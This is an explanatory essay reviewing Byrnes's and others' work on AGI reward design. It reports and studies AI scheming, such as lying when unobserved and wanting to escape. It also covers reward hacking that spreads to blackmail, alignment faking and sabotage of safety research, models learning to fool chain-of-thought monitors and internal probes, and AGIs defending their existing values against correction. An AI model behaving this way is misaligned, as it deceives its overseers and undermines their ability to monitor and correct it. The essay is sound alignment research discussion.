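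Byrnes accepted that Shah's counterargument was valid and revised the passage, which now grants that assistants might stop a comparably powerful AI from moving very far towards scheming. He still makes the narrower claim that the AGI would want to escape if it were certain of getting away with it. Parents can easily keep a small child off a rocket, he says, but preventing the child from wanting to go is much harder.

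Planning gives some support to this narrower claim. An agent with a good world model knows that the penalty comes from detection. If it becomes certain that nobody is checking, it can predict that the lie will earn 1 point with no penalty, however often the assistants caught it lying before. But its critic may have learned to assign a low value to lying itself, just as a person can dislike a drug that his brain would reward. Shah's argument gives good reason to expect honesty while the oversight lasts. Without oversight, the agent's behaviour would depend on whether its critic has learned to assign a low value to lying itself or only to getting caught.

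A commenter argued that training rewards an agent for what it did over a limited period, so power-seeking should become attractive only if it increases reward within that period, which is currently short. Byrnes replied that people's plans aren't limited in this way, and gave the example of his 10-year-old, who is pursuing a 30-year career plan. Another commenter expected training periods to grow to a year or even ten years, because many of the most valuable tasks can't be divided into short ones.

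### Rewards that depend on thoughts

Curiosity is the standard example of a reward that isn't behaviorist. In a common version, the agent gets more reward the worse its world model predicted what it would see:

r = |o − ô|²

where o is what the agent observes and ô is what it expected to observe. If two agents walk into the same room and only one of them is surprised, only that one gets a reward, although a camera on the wall would record the same behaviour from both. Rewards of this kind helped researchers to beat *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which points are so rare that an ordinary learner hardly ever finds any.

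Curiosity does nothing to make an agent honest. Byrnes has since added a note to his essay saying that curiosity makes alignment harder, presumably because it gives the agent another aim that people didn't choose. A reward that depends on thoughts can therefore be as bad as any other. Byrnes is interested in whether such a reward can do something that a behaviorist one can't, and his main evidence is human social drives.

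*Reward Function Design* illustrates this with a person who can press a button that would hurt some aliens. They are so far away that they could never affect him, and no one would find out. He still doesn't want to press it, because thinking about their suffering causes him displeasure as real and immediate as that of stubbing his toe. An AGI with a behaviorist reward would feel nothing comparable, since its reward function would receive no sign that anyone had been hurt. People also feel pride, which Byrnes attributes to Approval Reward, when nobody is looking.

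To put this into the lying example, let b be a reading, from 0 to 1, of how strongly the agent believes that it is deceiving someone, and let each lie cost a further 3b:

1 − 10p − 3b

With no checker, p is 0, and a deliberate lie still scores 1 − 3 = −2. The agent gains nothing by avoiding being watched, because the reading comes from its own thoughts.

### Whether an agent could fool its own reward function

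A reader of *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* asked whether the same argument would defeat any imperfect inner signal. In the formula above, a lie is rewarded again if the agent can keep the reading below one third while telling it. At 0.2, for example, the lie scores +0.4. "Follow the rules unless you can get away with it" then describes this reward function too, except that the agent has to avoid detection in its own thoughts. The reader still considered this kind of reward function an improvement. Byrnes partly agreed with the objection, since the argument clearly applies to curiosity, and said he hoped to explain when the argument breaks down.

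Byrnes gave part of the explanation in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (February 2026). In this kind of training, a tool reads an AI's internal activity, and the result affects the AI's reward or training objective. Eliezer Yudkowsky had warned in 2022 that training against a detector of bad thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, named this kind of training "The Most Forbidden Technique" because it spoils the tools people need to find out what a model is doing. Byrnes thinks they are right about the straightforward use of this technique on language models.

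He makes an exception for agents that store beliefs and desires separately and update them by separate rules. To simplify, let x be the world-model activity that represents the agent's current thought, and let the critic score that thought with the weighted sum w·x. When the thought leads to a reward r, which includes the inner reading, the weights w change by the same rule as a short-term predictor's weights, with r as the supervisory signal.

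The world model learns by a different rule, which doesn't include the reward r and changes the model's settings only to reduce the error in its predictions. If the agent believes it is deceiving Zoe, a penalty for that belief will make deceiving her less attractive but won't directly change how the world model represents deception. In a language model, by contrast, the same weights represent a situation and choose the response, so a penalty can change the activity that the tool reads.

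Byrnes added a correction a week or so later, after a discussion with Rhys Gould. Suppose the agent already has two deceptive plans, and the inner detector responds to only one of them. The penalty can't create the undetected plan, but if the agent happens to carry it out, the reward will reinforce it. The agent might also reach that plan gradually, through plans that the detector only partly detects. Separating beliefs from desires keeps the detector's output meaningful, but it doesn't stop the agent from choosing thoughts that the detector misclassifies.

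He thinks people do this often. For example, he suggests that many autistic adults find their innate reactions to other people overwhelming and have learned since childhood to direct their attention in ways that avoid those reactions. They can work out that someone is angry without having the immediate reaction that others would have. This is his own interpretation, and nobody in the exchange cited a study of it. If he is right, a person's social reward circuits can fail to respond to an accurate belief about someone's feelings, and the same might happen in an AGI.

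A commenter doubted that the brain has any such system for something as complicated as caring about other people's mental states, although he could imagine one for moving objects around. Another proposed dividing a language model as Byrnes suggests, by letting the inner reading change only the parameters that hold the model's desires. He wasn't sure that such parameters exist. Byrnes says only that the approach isn't obviously doomed and may turn out not to be viable.

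Small experiments could help to settle this. A reader of the 2025 essay suggested toy problems in which an agent is allowed to use only some of the information available to it, with a reward that penalizes patterns of thought associated with misbehaviour. Researchers could vary the reward to see which versions lead to misbehaviour quickly, slowly or never. Comparing an agent that has a separate critic and world model with one without that separation would test Byrnes's explanation fairly directly.

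### Reward hacking in language models

The evidence so far comes from language models, which developers increasingly train on tasks that a program can mark, such as passing software tests. In 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Baker and colleagues at OpenAI both described reward hacking in such training. In 2026, two researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote that AIs mostly try to do well in the ways that training might check. Byrnes's argument roughly predicts this, although trying to do well on checks is very different from plotting to escape.

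In a 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, models that learned to exploit flawed coding tasks went on to behave badly in unrelated situations. They reasoned about harmful goals, pretended to be aligned and sabotaged safety research. The most reliable remedy that Anthropic tested was inoculation prompting, telling the model during training that exploiting these particular tasks is acceptable. The model still cheats on the tasks, but its other behaviour changes little. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) summarises these results and repeats part of the experiment.

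Jose and Stastny found the same pattern with Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. Models that learned to cheat became more likely to blackmail someone or frame a colleague in simulated offices. Those trained with an inoculation prompt scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. However, Golechha and colleagues (2026) measured no benefit from inoculation prompts in the models they tried. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide this sort of misalignment, so that it appears only in certain contexts.

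The inoculation result matters for Byrnes's argument because the reward scored cheating the same way with and without the prompt. The difference was whether the model had been told that cheating was allowed. This suggests that how a model interprets its own behaviour affects the motives it develops, and that a reward for behaviour alone does not control that interpretation. But Anthropic reduced the damage by changing the instructions, without making the reward depend on the model's thoughts.

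A model's beliefs are harder to check. Jose and Stastny trained other copies of the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. These copies spoke well of reward hacking, even when challenged. But after learning to cheat, they behaved worse than models that had never seen the documents, with misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. The documents had made the model somewhat worse before it learned to cheat, mostly on one evaluation, but the difference remained when the researchers excluded that evaluation. A model's statements about its beliefs are also behaviour, so a reward based on them would still be behaviorist.

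### Why OpenAI keeps graders away from the chain of thought

Many language models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. It is the closest thing they have to readable thoughts. In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, monitors given only a model's actions and final answers did far worse than monitors given the chain of thought, and models were easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer.

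Baker and colleagues found that when they rewarded good reasoning directly, models learned to fool the monitor that judged it. A model that loses reward for writing down a plan to cheat can leave the plan out of its chain of thought and still cheat. OpenAI therefore tries not to show the chain of thought to the graders that determine rewards, so that people can keep using it to find problems.

This separation has sometimes failed by accident. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* (2026), graders that could see the chain of thought scored 1.5% of the training episodes for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking, and Anthropic made the same mistake in 8% of episodes for three of its models. OpenAI found no measurable effect on its graders' scores or on how easy its models were to monitor.

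The reviewer thought this evidence removed about 80% of the worry that the accident had caused him. He thought there was a roughly 3% chance that the training had taught models not to mention power-seeking goals or other alarming things. For example, if a model mentioned such a goal in one in every thousand episodes that the graders saw, and lost reward only then, mentions of it might disappear from the text without changing OpenAI's overall measure. He added that keeping graders away from the text may not be enough, because rewards for final answers can also affect how a model writes its reasoning, and new models learn partly from the outputs of older ones.

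### Detectors inside the reward

A model can learn to write its chain of thought differently, but a probe reads the model's internal activity instead of its text. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* distinguishes two ways to train with a probe. If the probe's score is part of the loss, the quantity that training directly minimizes, the model gets precise information about how to change its activity to satisfy the probe. If the score is part of a reward, as in Byrnes's proposal, the model learns only that some of its answers received more reward than others.

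Results so far are mixed, but better than the name "Most Forbidden Technique" suggests. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* reports that using probes as rewards reduced hallucinations (falsehoods stated as fact), and that the probes still worked as monitors afterwards. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (July 2026) gives the reduction as 58%, with the probes also checking answers while the model was in use. The probes read the activity of a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training couldn't affect the score by changing its own internal activity.

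In another experiment in that review, a penalty from a probe that was only about 80% accurate eliminated reward hacking in every run, doing better than a monitor that the researchers had deliberately made 90% accurate. This fits Shah's argument that an overseer's accuracy matters less than whether a learner can exploit its mistakes, although in a minority of runs the model showed signs of evading the monitor.

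Whether a model learns to evade a probe seems to depend on what else it could do to earn the reward. Taufeeque and colleagues found that sufficiently strong penalties produced honest models that performed as well as models with no incentive to cheat. Gupta and Jenner rewarded models for the behaviour that the probe was supposed to detect, so honesty couldn't earn a high reward, and the models learned to evade the probe. This is worrying for AGI because, if Byrnes is right that a secret copy of itself on the internet would help an AGI with nearly any goal, honesty will often earn less than the best available deception.

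The review recommends that developers always keep some detectors out of training, choose ones that work differently from those they train on, and use them to test the result. Critics of training on internal activity would reserve interpretability entirely for testing. Byrnes's design would have to use at least one inner detector in the reward permanently. Its programmers would therefore need other detectors that are never used in the reward, and would have to find out whether these failed in the same situations as those in the reward.

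### From language models to brain-like AGI

Byrnes writes in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* that aligning an AGI built as a reinforcement learning agent is different from aligning today's language models, and much harder. One reader thought many of the questions were the same, because a language model's reward can come from another model's interpretation of a written constitution, and such a reward is hardly simpler than a set of innate drives.

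The findings about reward hacking probably carry over only in part to a brain-like AGI. Jose and Stastny attribute the spread of bad behaviour to an association between cheating and being misaligned, which the model already has when this training begins. A brain-like AGI would start with random outputs and would have to learn any such association. Until it did, it might cheat on a test without becoming worse in other ways, but an inoculation prompt would also have no association to counter. The chain of thought may have no equivalent at all, because a brain-like AGI need not put its plans into words.

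The results with probes are more relevant, since any inner reward must be computed from activity that nobody has labelled. If Byrnes is right about separating beliefs from desires, a brain-like AGI should find it harder than a language model to make such a detector fail. But it would keep learning past the point where the experiments stopped, and would be much better at making plans of kinds its detector had never been applied to.

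Good behaviour in today's chatbots is weak evidence against Byrnes if, as he argues, they get most of their ability from imitating text. An agent that got its abilities from reinforcement learning would be far better at finding whatever its reward function missed. Training on tasks that a program can mark is closer to that case, and Byrnes notes that models trained this way have often lied and cheated. So far, such training has mostly confined each task to a closed environment, which he thinks has limited the damage. He expects developers to relax this limit to get more capable models, and he expects the good habits models learned from human text to matter less as reinforcement learning continues.

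## Whether human-like drives would survive new knowledge and great power

Suppose programmers found a reward function that made a young AGI care about people. The AGI would keep learning, and it might invent new technologies and become too powerful for anyone to correct. No person has ever lived under such conditions, so even a faithful copy of human drives might not keep the AGI kind.

### Desires that fit the reward too closely or too loosely

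In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes (2025) calls the updating of an AGI's desires "sculpting" because the updates keep shaping those desires to match the reward function. The AGI's beliefs can keep changing even if the sculpting stops.

Over-sculpting means the AGI's desires come to match the reward function's mistakes too. Suppose the reward function measures people's happiness with a face detector, which gives 0.8 for a cheerful person and, by mistake, 1 for a new kind of animated face. The AGI's critic initially values the animation at 0.1. With a learning rate of 0.1, one viewing raises this to 0.19, and 15 viewings raise it to about 0.81, so the AGI now prefers watching the animation to cheering people up, which is worth 0.8.

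A programmer could have prevented this by stopping the updates at the start. But an AGI whose desires no longer follow the reward will keep wanting whatever it wanted when the updates stopped, even if that was wrong or no longer makes sense. This problem is called under-sculpting, and in this framing it causes goal misgeneralization, while specification gaming happens because desires keep updating. A reader pointed out that the terms "over-sculpting" and "under-sculpting" suggest a safe middle, whereas an AGI could easily have both problems at once.

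### Why stopping early doesn't work

The simplest remedy would be to set the learning rate for desires to zero after a fixed time. This resembles early stopping, which machine learning textbooks recommend for models that would otherwise memorise the noise in their data. Early stopping works because the true pattern is usually simpler than the noise, so the model learns the pattern first.

Byrnes doubts that the desire a designer intends is simpler than similar but wrong ones. For example, "don't mislead people" and "don't get caught misleading people" both require the AGI to keep track of what others believe. He expects an AGI to learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest, in which case stopping training early would preserve the wrong desire.

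In 2023, Byrnes sketched a more selective plan. Developers would find the AGI's concept of something like "human flourishing", make the AGI desire it very strongly, and limit later updates so that no other desire could rival it. He has since become more pessimistic about this plan because a concept is a bundle of associations that changes as the AGI learns, a problem he calls concept extrapolation.

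For example, suppose the AGI's concept of flourishing weights health at 0.4, company at 0.3 and free choice at 0.3. Ordinary life scores 0.6 on each, for a total of 0.6. Then someone invents a drug that brings perfect health and constant company but removes any wish to choose. It scores 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, so the AGI prefers the drug, and with updates limited, no later experience would correct that preference. The AGI might also replace its old concept with a more accurate one that had no value attached, and so become indifferent to people.

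Byrnes thinks we underestimate this problem because "flourishing" is nearly a synonym for "good". To judge whether a strange future would count as flourishing, we picture it from several angles and notice how we feel about it. The word seems to extend well to new cases because we consult our social instincts each time. An AGI with only a stored concept would have no such instincts to consult, which is an argument for giving it human-like drives instead.

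One reader replied that models like Claude Opus already reason sensibly about unfamiliar moral questions. Byrnes had anticipated this objection in the essay, noting that the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, so these questions may not be truly unfamiliar to a language model in the way our world would be to an ancient Egyptian. But the reader also doubted that people handle truly unfamiliar questions well, since by ancient Egyptian standards we are terrible at worshipping Ra. Byrnes answered that he might have been missing something and thinking about the illusion in the wrong way.

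### Omega and the aliens

Byrnes also used under-sculpting to explain why a person wouldn't press a button that hurt distant aliens, even if nobody would ever know. In the story, an all-powerful being called Omega offers this person a new deal each day. On the first day, he presses the button, which puts an annoying speck of dust in one alien's eye, and in return Omega protects 100,000 people from HIV. The deals get steadily worse, and on the tenth day he refuses to destroy a planet of billions of happy aliens in exchange for a small bubble tea for his spouse.

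Byrnes gives two reasons why a series of profitable deals wouldn't teach him to enjoy hurting aliens, even if an AGI rewarded for breaking rules undetected learns to want worse and worse things. The first is that the thought of their suffering displeases him. The second, which he gave in 2025, is selective under-sculpting. In his theory, the predictor that recognises other people learns only when someone is physically present, so people don't unlearn their compassion for those who are absent.

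By July 2026, Byrnes thought he had overstated the connection between under-sculpting and kindness. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he writes that the Omega case depends on the reward function responding to the belief that the aliens are happy. Without such a reward, pausing updates leads to things like phobias. Someone who panics at the thought of a spider may keep panicking after thousands of harmless encounters, because the panic itself serves as evidence that spiders are frightening. A designer who paused an AGI's updates would preserve whatever reactions it had, good or bad.

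### The updating and value-drift dilemmas

Byrnes presents these difficulties as two dilemmas. The first concerns an AGI that gets its gut reactions from labels such as "honest" and "dishonest". If it keeps updating from the labels, new technology will eventually create cases where the labels no longer match what the designers meant. If it stops updating, its old reactions lose their meaning as its understanding of the world changes.

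The second dilemma is whether to lock in values such as "torture is bad". Without locked-in values, nobody can predict what the AGI will want after radical changes in technology. But locking them in stops the AGI from developing morally, and the fixed rules may become brittle as circumstances change.

For a while, Byrnes kept rejecting plans, some because of one side of a dilemma and others because of the opposite side, until it seemed that no solution could exist. He then noticed that both dilemmas would apply to humanity's future even if AGI were impossible. He now mostly favours letting values keep updating, as happens among people, instead of locking them in.

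He would rely on the AGI to protect the values it cares about. An agent that wanted to cure cancer would want to keep that desire, and an AGI could similarly foresee that a series of changes would lead it to accept torture, and avoid them. A commenter made a similar proposal but warned against an AI that would refuse to change because it might lose some randomly initialised concept, which he labelled "6a67d".

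That warning points to a serious weakness, because foresight would protect whatever the AGI valued when it became capable of foresight, including any mistakes. If it already preferred animated faces to cheerful people, it would defend that preference just as skilfully. The programmers would therefore have to get its values roughly right while it was still too limited to resist correction.

Byrnes hopes that his favoured design, the truth-seeking adviser, could postpone some of the trouble by thinking about new technologies before anyone deploys them. But he admits that philosophy alone can disrupt an agent's concepts. He also expects many common-sense ideas about what is good to stop making sense with a better understanding of consciousness and free will.

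### Who counts as a person

Sympathy helps only those whom the AGI recognises as having feelings. If it failed to recognise some people's feelings, it might treat them as most of us treat bacteria. It might also attribute feelings to teddy bears and spend resources that people needed on the bears' welfare. Byrnes calls this the problem of getting the right moral circle.

In his account, people's innate detectors for faces, voices and touch reliably lead them to care about their families and never about bacteria. People differ on whether they care about things in between, such as bees. Someone who thinks of bees as little machines may start to care about them after reading a blog post or seeing friends take an interest, and the opposite also happens.

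Byrnes speculates that the moral circle once shifted across a whole region. Before roughly 1300 to 800 BC, he suggests, realistic images in the Near East generally seemed alive to adults, which might explain why Mesopotamians fed and dressed their statues and took them to visit other idols. If he is right, the same innate detectors can produce different moral circles in different cultures, so copying them into an AGI wouldn't settle whom it cares about.

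People without a face or voice, such as those who have uploaded their minds to computers, may be the hardest for the AGI to detect. Byrnes wants people to have that option, so the AGI would have to care about them through what it had learned from other people. The detector's errors probably wouldn't be random. If it missed 1% of 8 billion people, those 80 million might well have something in common, such as being unable to speak.

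An AGI could also have a motive to overlook people. Byrnes thinks we constantly make half-conscious decisions to empathise with someone or shut them out, partly based on which feels better. Suppose that thinking about a suffering stranger has a reward of −0.3 and the effort of helping has a reward of −0.5. Looking away has a reward of 0, so a person will look away unless the stranger's relief has a reward above 0.5. Greater power would let an AGI help with less effort, but it would also know about far more suffering than any person does, so it would have more to avoid.

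An AGI's concern for people might also fade with distance. A commenter on Byrnes's 2026 notes imagined an AGI devoted to national security that cared less about people the further they were from it in geography or ideology. Someone ten times as far away would count for a hundredth as much if its concern fell with the square of the distance, or a ten-thousandth as much if it fell with the fourth power. Either AGI might seem perfectly kind to the people testing it.

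### Honesty without the risk of being caught

Byrnes argued with himself for a long time about whether kindness depends on the possibility of punishment. He presents the argument as a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist.

The pessimist starts from why Byrnes himself is honest. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed, which deters him only while getting caught seems possible. A superintelligence could find lies for which getting caught was practically inconceivable, and nothing would deter it from telling them. On this view, Approval Reward can produce cooperation among people of similar power, who can catch and shame each other, but it would fail between a superintelligence and humans.

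The optimist points to pride, which can depend on an imaginary judge such as a cartoon character. The pessimist replies that some people write themselves into fan fiction so that their hero can compliment them. The optimist dismisses this as very uncommon.

The pessimist's better point is that imagined approval may depend on occasional real approval. People can become unstable when they are deprived of company or have unchecked power over others. The optimist's counterexample is Lee Kuan Yew, who had great though not absolute power in Singapore for about 30 years and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. If people do need real approval, perhaps designers could find the mechanism responsible and adjust it in an AGI. The pessimist doubts this because of the updating dilemma. Without real encounters, the reactions that support pride would stop updating and gradually lose their meaning.

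The optimist then notes that Byrnes fears getting caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind it, although open disagreement hardly bothers him. The optimist concludes that Byrnes is afraid of falling short of his idea of himself as honest and correct, in private as well as in public. This fear would be much safer in an AGI than a fear of exposure, since a ruthless AGI that only feared exposure would wait until it had an excellent plan.

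Byrnes concludes that motives of this kind can survive extreme differences in power, but only if the AGI acquires them in the right way. His evidence is weak on the most important point, which is how people act when nobody can reward or shame them. Someone who tells an awkward truth among colleagues still lives with people who can do either, so his honesty doesn't show how he would act without them.

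### Outcomes and conduct

Byrnes's hopes depend on consequentialist desires not overpowering pride and similar desires about conduct. *Reward Function Design* illustrates the difference with a restaurant customer who pays a cent to swap an onion pizza for a pineapple one, another cent to swap that for mushroom, another to go back to pineapple, and so on. He is wasting his money if he cares only about which pizza he ends up with, but not if he enjoys making the waiter run back and forth.

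An AGI could have both kinds of desire. Byrnes imagines one that scores each plan for how many paperclips it would produce and for whether people would remain in control, then averages the two scores. A plan to seize every factory might score 1 for paperclips and 0 for control, an average of 0.5. A plan that people could stop at any time might score 0.6 and 1, an average of 0.8, so the AGI would choose it. The AGI has to want people to remain in control, because if it wanted only that they end up in control, it could take over now and hand power back later.

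One commenter on *Perils* expected a very capable agent to treat desires about conduct as obstacles to plan around. He gave the example of a man whose quickest way to work goes through a foul-smelling passage. The man can wear a mask, and his dislike of the smell gives him no reason not to. An AGI with an aversion to misleading people might similarly find a kind of deception that didn't trigger the aversion, or train itself not to feel it. The commenter thought only a desire covering the agent's whole future would resist this, because the agent would then see losing the desire as bad too. Pride might work, since someone proud of being honest would be ashamed of a plan to become comfortable with lying.

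The pessimist in Byrnes's dialogue raises a slower version of the problem. Suppose an AGI's sympathy makes it want to fill the universe with bliss, while its pride makes it respect social norms. If it did this all at once, it would gain 1 from the outcome and lose 2 in shame, so it refuses. But if it gets there in 50 steps, each of which shifts the norms slightly, it gains 0.02 from each step and loses only 0.01 in shame by the norms of the day, so it takes every step.

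The optimist replies that this assumes the AGI's pride is short-sighted. An AGI with foresight would see where the 50 steps led, score the whole series as 1 − 2 = −1 by its present norms, and refuse the first step. Human culture drifts because nobody is in charge of it, but a single superintelligence could plan ahead. The pessimist complains that the optimist wants pride to ignore consequences to keep the AGI nice, but to foresee them to prevent drift. The optimist answers that an agent can care about the story of its whole life, including both cooperating now and helping to bring about a good future. The pessimist points out that these two aims will sometimes conflict, and that the optimist has no proof the AGI would then choose the right one.

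The optimist also argues more generally that some intermediate strength of sympathy should matter without overwhelming everything else, since infinitely strong sympathy would make the AGI pursue bliss ruthlessly and infinitely weak sympathy would do nothing. But the right strength may depend on how much the AGI can do. If greater power raised the possible gain from 1 to 1,000 while the shame stayed at 2, sympathy would have to be more than 500 times weaker than it was in the laboratory for shame to still outweigh the gain. The balance could survive if shame grew with the size of the wrong, or if sympathy had a ceiling, as in simulated agents whose needs have set points.

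Human behavior gives the optimist some evidence, since people don't usually force each other into lives of artificial pleasure. The pessimist suspects that human culture is slowly heading that way. Byrnes concludes that the problem isn't unsolvable in principle, but that designers could easily get the balance wrong.

### Soares on the accidents behind kindness

Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thinks the problem arises before an AGI gains any power. In *Niceness is unnatural* (2022), he argues against the hope that an AI would become kind by growing up among other agents that rewarded cooperation. Supporters can point out that sociopathy never became the norm among humans, perhaps because people are good at spotting those who only pretend to care.

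Soares replies that kindness was one solution among several. It helped our ancestors have more children, presumably by making alliances easier, but they could have got the same benefit from a reputation for honesty or minds that others could easily read. An AI trained to cooperate might adopt one of these alternatives and never care about anyone.

Human kindness also depends on many details, such as which of other people's goals we adopt, how strongly and for how long, and which kinds of cheating we react to. If these details were different in another mind, we might not recognise the result as kindness. Power corrupts people in familiar ways, but it might corrupt an AI in a way nobody had thought to guard against. Soares suspects that empathy depends on people using the same mental machinery to model themselves and others, which an AI might not do.

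Soares's most worrying argument is about reflection. Suppose an AI notices that it is kind to a smiling person in front of its camera but not to people it can't see. A person in that position might decide to care about distant people too, but the AI might stop caring about the person in front of it. Small differences in how minds resolve such conflicts could lead to large differences in behaviour. He gives the human example of someone who enjoys sneering at opponents but eventually gives it up because of a slight doubt, even though the pleasure was much stronger.

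Much of this argues against expecting kindness to emerge from training. Byrnes agrees that it won't arise by default, and wants to work out the human mechanism and write it into the source code. A commenter in a related discussion similarly noted that the Wright brothers learned to fly by studying birds, without re-evolving them. Copying the mechanism weakens the argument that evolution could have taken another path. But Byrnes can't yet say how the brain decides who is a friend, and a designer would have to make up whatever details he couldn't explain. Copying also doesn't solve the problem of reflection, because the smiling face in front of the camera is very close to what Byrnes's detectors would respond to.

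Other researchers think imperfect drives are less likely to lead to disaster. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* describes strange, inhuman motives as a real danger in AIs built with current methods, but a less worrying one than Yudkowsky and Soares believe, especially at intermediate levels of capability. If so, AIs at that level might help people make later ones safe. Byrnes's scenario leaves little time for this, because he expects powerful brain-like AGI to become far more powerful soon after it appears.

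Paul Christiano has argued that an AI might plausibly be at least somewhat nice to us, much as people are somewhat nice to animals. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?* describes the exchange over this argument as unresolved. The comparison is only mildly reassuring, because people treat most of the animals they eat badly. Byrnes tends to expect blatant failures when an AGI extends a concept badly, but he admits he has no crisp argument for this feeling.

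### Dai on the safety of human values

Even an AGI that copied people perfectly might not be safe. Wei Dai, in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018), observes that machine learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data, and sees no reason to think human values are any different. Even a well-meaning AI could give people so much power so quickly that their moral development couldn't keep up. The wiki page *Human safety problem* quotes a description of a human as "a really badly designed AI" that has passed safety tests only on a very narrow range of inputs.

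Dai gives the example of a future computer game player who discovers that the game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient. May the player switch it off? Does it matter if the player saves the game first but never intends to reload it, or if identical creatures are living in other copies? Leaving the game on forever might not be safe either, because it could waste resources that would do more good elsewhere. Our instincts developed in a world without such questions, so there is little reason to trust them here.

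A reader objected that instincts are a safety check on reasoning. When a grand theory of society implies that we should kill a whole class of people, a gut feeling that this is wrong may be the only thing that stops us. Dai came to see instinct and reasoning as checks on each other. But both can be wrong in the same direction, and he suggests that Nazism and cults show how people can exploit this. A superintelligence could search for persuasive but mistaken arguments much more thoroughly than a cult leader could.

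A designer who accepted Dai's view would have to worry about both the AGI and its users. An AGI with human-like drives might convince itself of a terrible theory, then persuade everyone else. Dai also sees an opportunity, since an AI built from scratch might be safer than people or might help them reflect more carefully. One reader of Byrnes's essay went further, writing that he would rather have a being with the morality of Claude Opus rule the world than a randomly selected human.

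### What human kindness proves

Byrnes usually answers pessimists by pointing out that some people care about strangers who can never repay them, so at least one combination of reward function and learning algorithm can produce such an agent. He considers indifference the default (most people don't care whether a tree has an odd or even number of leaves) and thinks compassion is what needs explaining.

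A commenter suspected that at least 1% to 5% of people would keep pressing Omega's button, however many aliens died. Byrnes agreed, and said he meant only to show that kindness is possible, not that it is common. He needs only one kind of person who would stay compassionate with almost unlimited power to gain and no chance of being caught. People who lack compassion also matter to a designer, because they show that ordinary intelligence and a human childhood don't guarantee it.

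Childhood is harder to separate from the drives. Byrnes says that identical twins raised by different families in the same country end up about as similar in personality as twins raised together, and concludes that parents have little lasting effect on their children's values. If he is right, an AGI might not need an especially loving upbringing. But all these twins grew up with human bodies among other people, so comparing them can't show what the same drives would do without a human childhood. Byrnes himself thinks that an identical twin of Nelson Mandela who had lived among the Yanomami of the Amazon would have had quite different goals.

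Culture further limits what the human example can prove about human-like drives. A reader of *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* pointed out that for most of history almost nobody objected to slavery, including people who saw slaves suffer every day. He thinks much of our morality comes from centuries of reasoning and from the benefits of cooperation, and that people absorb this morality until they feel it viscerally. Byrnes replied that moral movements still draw on innate feelings such as compassion and indignation, and that people absorb a culture because their drives make them want to. Both may be right, but people with normal human drives kept slaves for thousands of years, so an AGI with those drives might also need the right culture, and might not keep that culture.

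The proof is weakest on power. The commenter who wrote about Omega's button also argued that people behave well largely because they depend on each other and usually get caught when they don't. He cited the colonisation of Africa and the United Fruit Company's dealings in Latin America as cases where no higher authority could punish those responsible. Byrnes said he thought he agreed with all of this. He had once asked a chatbot for rulers whom absolute power hadn't corrupted, and it listed Marcus Aurelius, Ashoka, Cincinnatus, Atatürk, Lee Kuan Yew and Mandela, though he says he knows little about any of them. Even if all six deserve their reputations, each depended on other people to carry out his orders and grow his food.

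People also can't easily rewrite themselves. Another commenter suggested that we accept changes in our values partly because we don't plan hard enough to think of preventing them, and that an AGI much cleverer than any human might not accept such changes. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes argues that people avoid ruthlessness because of Approval Reward, not simply because they aren't smart or reflective enough. If he is right, greater intelligence wouldn't by itself make an AGI ruthless. But no human example can show whether an agent that could delete its Approval Reward would keep it.
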